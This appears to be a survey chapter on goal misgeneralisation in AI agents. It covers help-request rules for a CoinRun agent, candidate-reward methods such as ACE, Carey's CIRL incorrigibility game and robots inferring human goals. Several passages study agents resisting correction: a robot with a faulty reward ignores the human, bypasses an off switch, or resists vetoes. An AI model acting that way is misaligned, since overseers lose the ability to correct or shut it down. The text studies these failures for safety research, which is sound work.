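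### When a CoinRun agent asks for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) added a rule for when a trained agent should ask for help, without retraining it. They used a CoinRun agent that had learned to run to the right. When the rule called for help, a second agent, trained with the coin in random places, chose the next action. They measured how often the agent reached the coin at each rate of asking, over 1,000 levels.

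Five of their rules measured how unsure the agent was of its next action. Under one, the agent asked for help when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold taken from the training levels. With each of the five, the agent did better than it did unaided, even when it rarely asked for help, and none of the rules was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it reached a coin in the middle of the level.

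Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent realises at the wall that there is no coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so it had little experience of standing there with the level still running. Neither explanation involves doubt about the goal. Such doubt also need not appear in the action probabilities. A junction agent that always turns left gives that action a probability of 1, even though turning left misses the food in one episode out of ten.

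The researchers tried to detect unfamiliar observations with Deep SVDD, a method that learns to enclose the training data in the smallest possible sphere and treats points far from the centre as anomalies. It barely beat the five earlier rules when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin occupies so few pixels, but did better when applied to the activations of the agent's penultimate layer. Asking at random moments worked about as well as this method and significantly better than the action-based rules. Random requests probably helped because many of them came before the agent had passed the coin.

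To find out how much better a rule could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules on the test levels, which designers could not normally do. Both far outperformed every other method.

| What the trained rule observed | Asked when the coin was present | Asked when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| The agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

Under the second rule, the agent asked for help near ledges, where a coin often lay, but its requests did not seem to depend on the coin. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin. That is plausible for the layer they used, but they did not probe for the coin, and earlier layers might still represent it. In either case, a rule based only on features from the layer they used cannot reliably trigger a request at the right moment.

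### Learning when to ask

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments, and no method was best in more than three. Asking for help at random was again hard to beat. In 15 environments, among rules trained with access to the test conditions, those that included the raw observation did better than those that used only the agent's internals. The benchmark made the CoinRun levels harder but did not move the coin, so the results concern lost skill more than a wrong goal. They do show that the agent's internals are a weak guide in more than one game.

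A robot can also learn when to ask for help by training on records of past help. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (Jiang, Paris and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy on data about how helpful earlier human interventions were and how much progress the robot made alone. In simulation and with real users, the policy made fewer unnecessary requests and supported novices without holding experts back. It directly estimates the value of asking, so it needs no explicit belief about the goal. But if the records came from a junction where the food was usually on the left, the policy would also learn that answers are rarely worth 0.2.

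Some work also offers formal guarantees. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) models an agent that should do nearly as well as a mentor while asking for help less and less often. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can do this in environments where some mistakes are permanent. Both its total regret and its number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps.

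Their agent becomes self-sufficient by applying what it has learned in one state to similar ones. This works when similar states require similar actions, but they don't at the windowless junction, so an agent that stops asking there goes back to guessing.

### Keeping both the coin and the wall

An agent can ask a more useful question if it knows which goals it might be meant to pursue. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent on the usual CoinRun levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin in a different place, without receiving any reward, and saved the images from its first 50 steps in each. An algorithm called ACE used these images, along with rewarded and unrewarded images from training, to produce two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the end of the level and the other to getting the coin.

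The researchers used the candidates in two ways. A "prudent" agent maximised their average. For the other agent, a person compared an image that scored highly under each candidate and picked the right one, which supplies a single bit of information. This agent then trained for 100,000 steps on the chosen reward. Tests on 50,000 new levels gave these results:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
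|---|---|
| Random mixture of rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

The first row is the baseline, because an agent that runs right often hits the coin by accident. Standard training gained 3.6 percentage points over that baseline, and the human choice gained 16.2. With the human choice, the agent also turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind, but it still missed more than a quarter of the coins. Without a figure for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining loss comes from the goal and how much from skill. The title's claim to have solved goal misgeneralisation is too strong for these results.

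Averaging helps in CoinRun because an agent can often pursue both goals in one run. It would not help at the one-visit junction, where the agent must choose between the ends. All the improvement there comes from the human's bit, and the agent needs a new bit whenever the food moves.

ACE was proprietary in 2023, but Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, describe a version for classifiers that sort examples into two classes. Two output heads learn the same training labels. The algorithm also receives unlabelled examples from the new setting and finds the $k$ that the heads are most likely to label 0 and 1 respectively, and the $k$ most likely to get the reverse. Calling these sets $T_{01}$ and $T_{10}$, it adds the loss

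$$\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{01}}\big[\ell_1(0\mid x)+\ell_2(1\mid x)\big]+\frac1k\sum_{x\in T_{10}}\big[\ell_1(1\mid x)+\ell_2(0\mid x)\big],$$

where $\ell_i(y\mid x)$ is small when head $i$ confidently gives example $x$ the label $y$. Training therefore widens the disagreements that already exist and leaves the other examples alone. Lee et al., in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, had published a similar method, DivDis, which learns several hypotheses and then selects one with a few labels from the new setting.

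On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs with misleading backgrounds, ordinary training correctly classified 51.1% of images in the worst-performing group. DivDis reached 67.7% and the better version of ACE 70.9%. ACE needs an estimate of how often the candidates disagree in the new data, and it does poorly if the estimate is too high. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the candidates may disagree about something irrelevant. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* reports that the best learning algorithm for such methods depends on the unlabelled data, and that adding candidates does not remove the problem in practice.

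### A belief that excludes the true goal

A helper's answers do not correct an agent that is too sure of its goal, even when asking carries no penalty. Suppose the agent assumes that the helper is wrong 1% of the time, and the helper tells it to go right. If the agent was 90% sure that it should go left, its belief that it should go right rises from 10% to 92%, and it goes right. If it was 99.9% sure, that belief rises only from 0.1% to 9%, so it treats the answer as a mistake and goes left.

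Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs a game in which the candidate goals themselves are faulty. A safe path is worth 1. A risky path is worth $2-52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the human knows which. In 10% of cases, a programming error flips a sign and the robot values the risky path at $2+52\theta$. It then expects at least 2 from that path whatever it believes about $\theta$, so it takes the path whatever the human does. If $\theta=1$, it loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the average payoff by 2.5, more than the robot could make up in the other cases.

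Adding an off switch on the risky path does not help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by ignoring it. The earlier theorems about deference do not apply, since they assume the robot's belief is correct. Carey's partial remedy is to hard-code obedience to the switch. The human can then recommend the safe path and shut down a robot that departs from it, which earns 0.9 on average. But if the robot can reach its destination by a route that avoids the switch, it takes that route.

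Another reply, proposed by Milli and colleagues, is to have the robot first test its model by following the human's recommendations for a fixed period, then defer permanently if the model predicted them badly. Carey points out that this fails if the model treats two different actions as one. If the robot cannot distinguish shutting down from carrying on, for example, its predictions may appear perfect, and the test would not make it defer.

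These constructed games show that uncertainty among the wrong goals can be as harmful as certainty about a single wrong goal, but not how often such errors occur in practice. Designers can widen the set of candidate goals, but covering everything that might matter is intractable. Carey therefore recommends a small, separately verified shutdown mechanism that works even when the rest of the system is wrong, and thinks it is feasible to describe one in the same framework.

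### Misreading what people do

An agent can have the true goal among its candidates and still draw the wrong conclusion from good evidence. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a human who are building one of two shapes, A or B. Two blocks are already stacked. The human's only good move for A is to add a block at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good.

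A robot that reads actions literally assumes that someone building B would choose the side half the time. If its belief in A was $b$, a block at the side raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

This stays below one half whenever $b$ is below one third. So if the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of B, it finishes B even when the human wants A and makes the best possible move. A block on top would only make the robot more confident in B. The human cannot correct the robot in the next move, even though the robot is uncertain and reasons validly.

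Lazarski and Fisac solve this with a robot that expects the human to choose moves with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wanted B would have reason to put the block on top, since that move clearly signals B, so the robot now treats a block at the side as evidence for A. They prove that this lets the robot identify the goal in one step in a class of games where the human's actions can distinguish the goals, and they test it on the block-building task.

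People do not always think about the robot when they act, so someone who wants B and puts a block at the side out of habit would now get A. Lazarski and Fisac argue that the robot's greater responsiveness gives the human more control, whether or not its model of the human is accurate. This is a good reason to prefer the robot when the human can learn how it responds, but a weaker one when the human is new to the robot and has only one move.

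How rational the robot assumes the human to be also matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied this assumption and found that their robot's regret was lowest at an intermediate value. When the robot assumed random behaviour, it learned nothing from what it observed, and when it assumed perfect rationality, too many goals would lead to the same path for it to tell them apart.

Designers can replace such assumptions with data. In the Minecraft game, simulated humans trained purely to maximise reward finished at least 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Models that combined planning with imitation of recorded players matched people's pace much better and produced the best assistants. Real players rated these assistants well, which is encouraging, but the recordings covered only five people, so someone who builds very differently could still mislead the assistants.

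### Asking without being uncertain

The assistance game specifies an agent that wants what the human wants but is uncertain what that is. Such an agent has to be produced by training, which may instead produce one that only behaves like it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises this problem for the off-switch result, which assumes the agent is already trying to optimise the human's utility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) connects the problem to goal misgeneralisation: an agent trained on a goal about human welfare may learn a different goal, and whatever goal it learns can give it an incentive to resist human vetoes.

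Asking could itself misgeneralise, as the junction example shows. Suppose half of the training corridors have a clear window, the other half have a curtain across the window, and asking reduces the return only slightly. The best policy is to ask only when there is a curtain. An agent could learn to ask when it cannot tell where the food is, or to ask when it sees a curtain. Both rules earn the same return in training, and both make the agent look as if it asks because it is uncertain. If the window is fogged in deployment, an agent with the second rule turns left without asking, because there is no curtain.

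An explicit belief makes this easier to detect, because designers can compare the agent's stated probabilities with what it does, but the comparison is not conclusive. AssistanceZero performed just as well when the researchers turned off its search procedure in testing and let the policy output choose actions directly. Its behaviour then no longer depended on a search that used the predicted plan, although the same network produced both the plan and the policy output.

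Designers can test the asking rule like any other goal. They can fog the window, or leave the curtain drawn and put a working lamp beside it, and check whether the agent asks only when it lacks the answer. The regret-seeking adversary that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used could search for such corridors if the generator can produce fog. Designers can also edit the agent's internal belief about the food. If the agent stops asking when the edited belief is certain and starts again when it is evenly split, the belief controls the asking. If the agent still asks whenever the curtain is drawn, regardless of the edit, it has learned a proxy for uncertainty.
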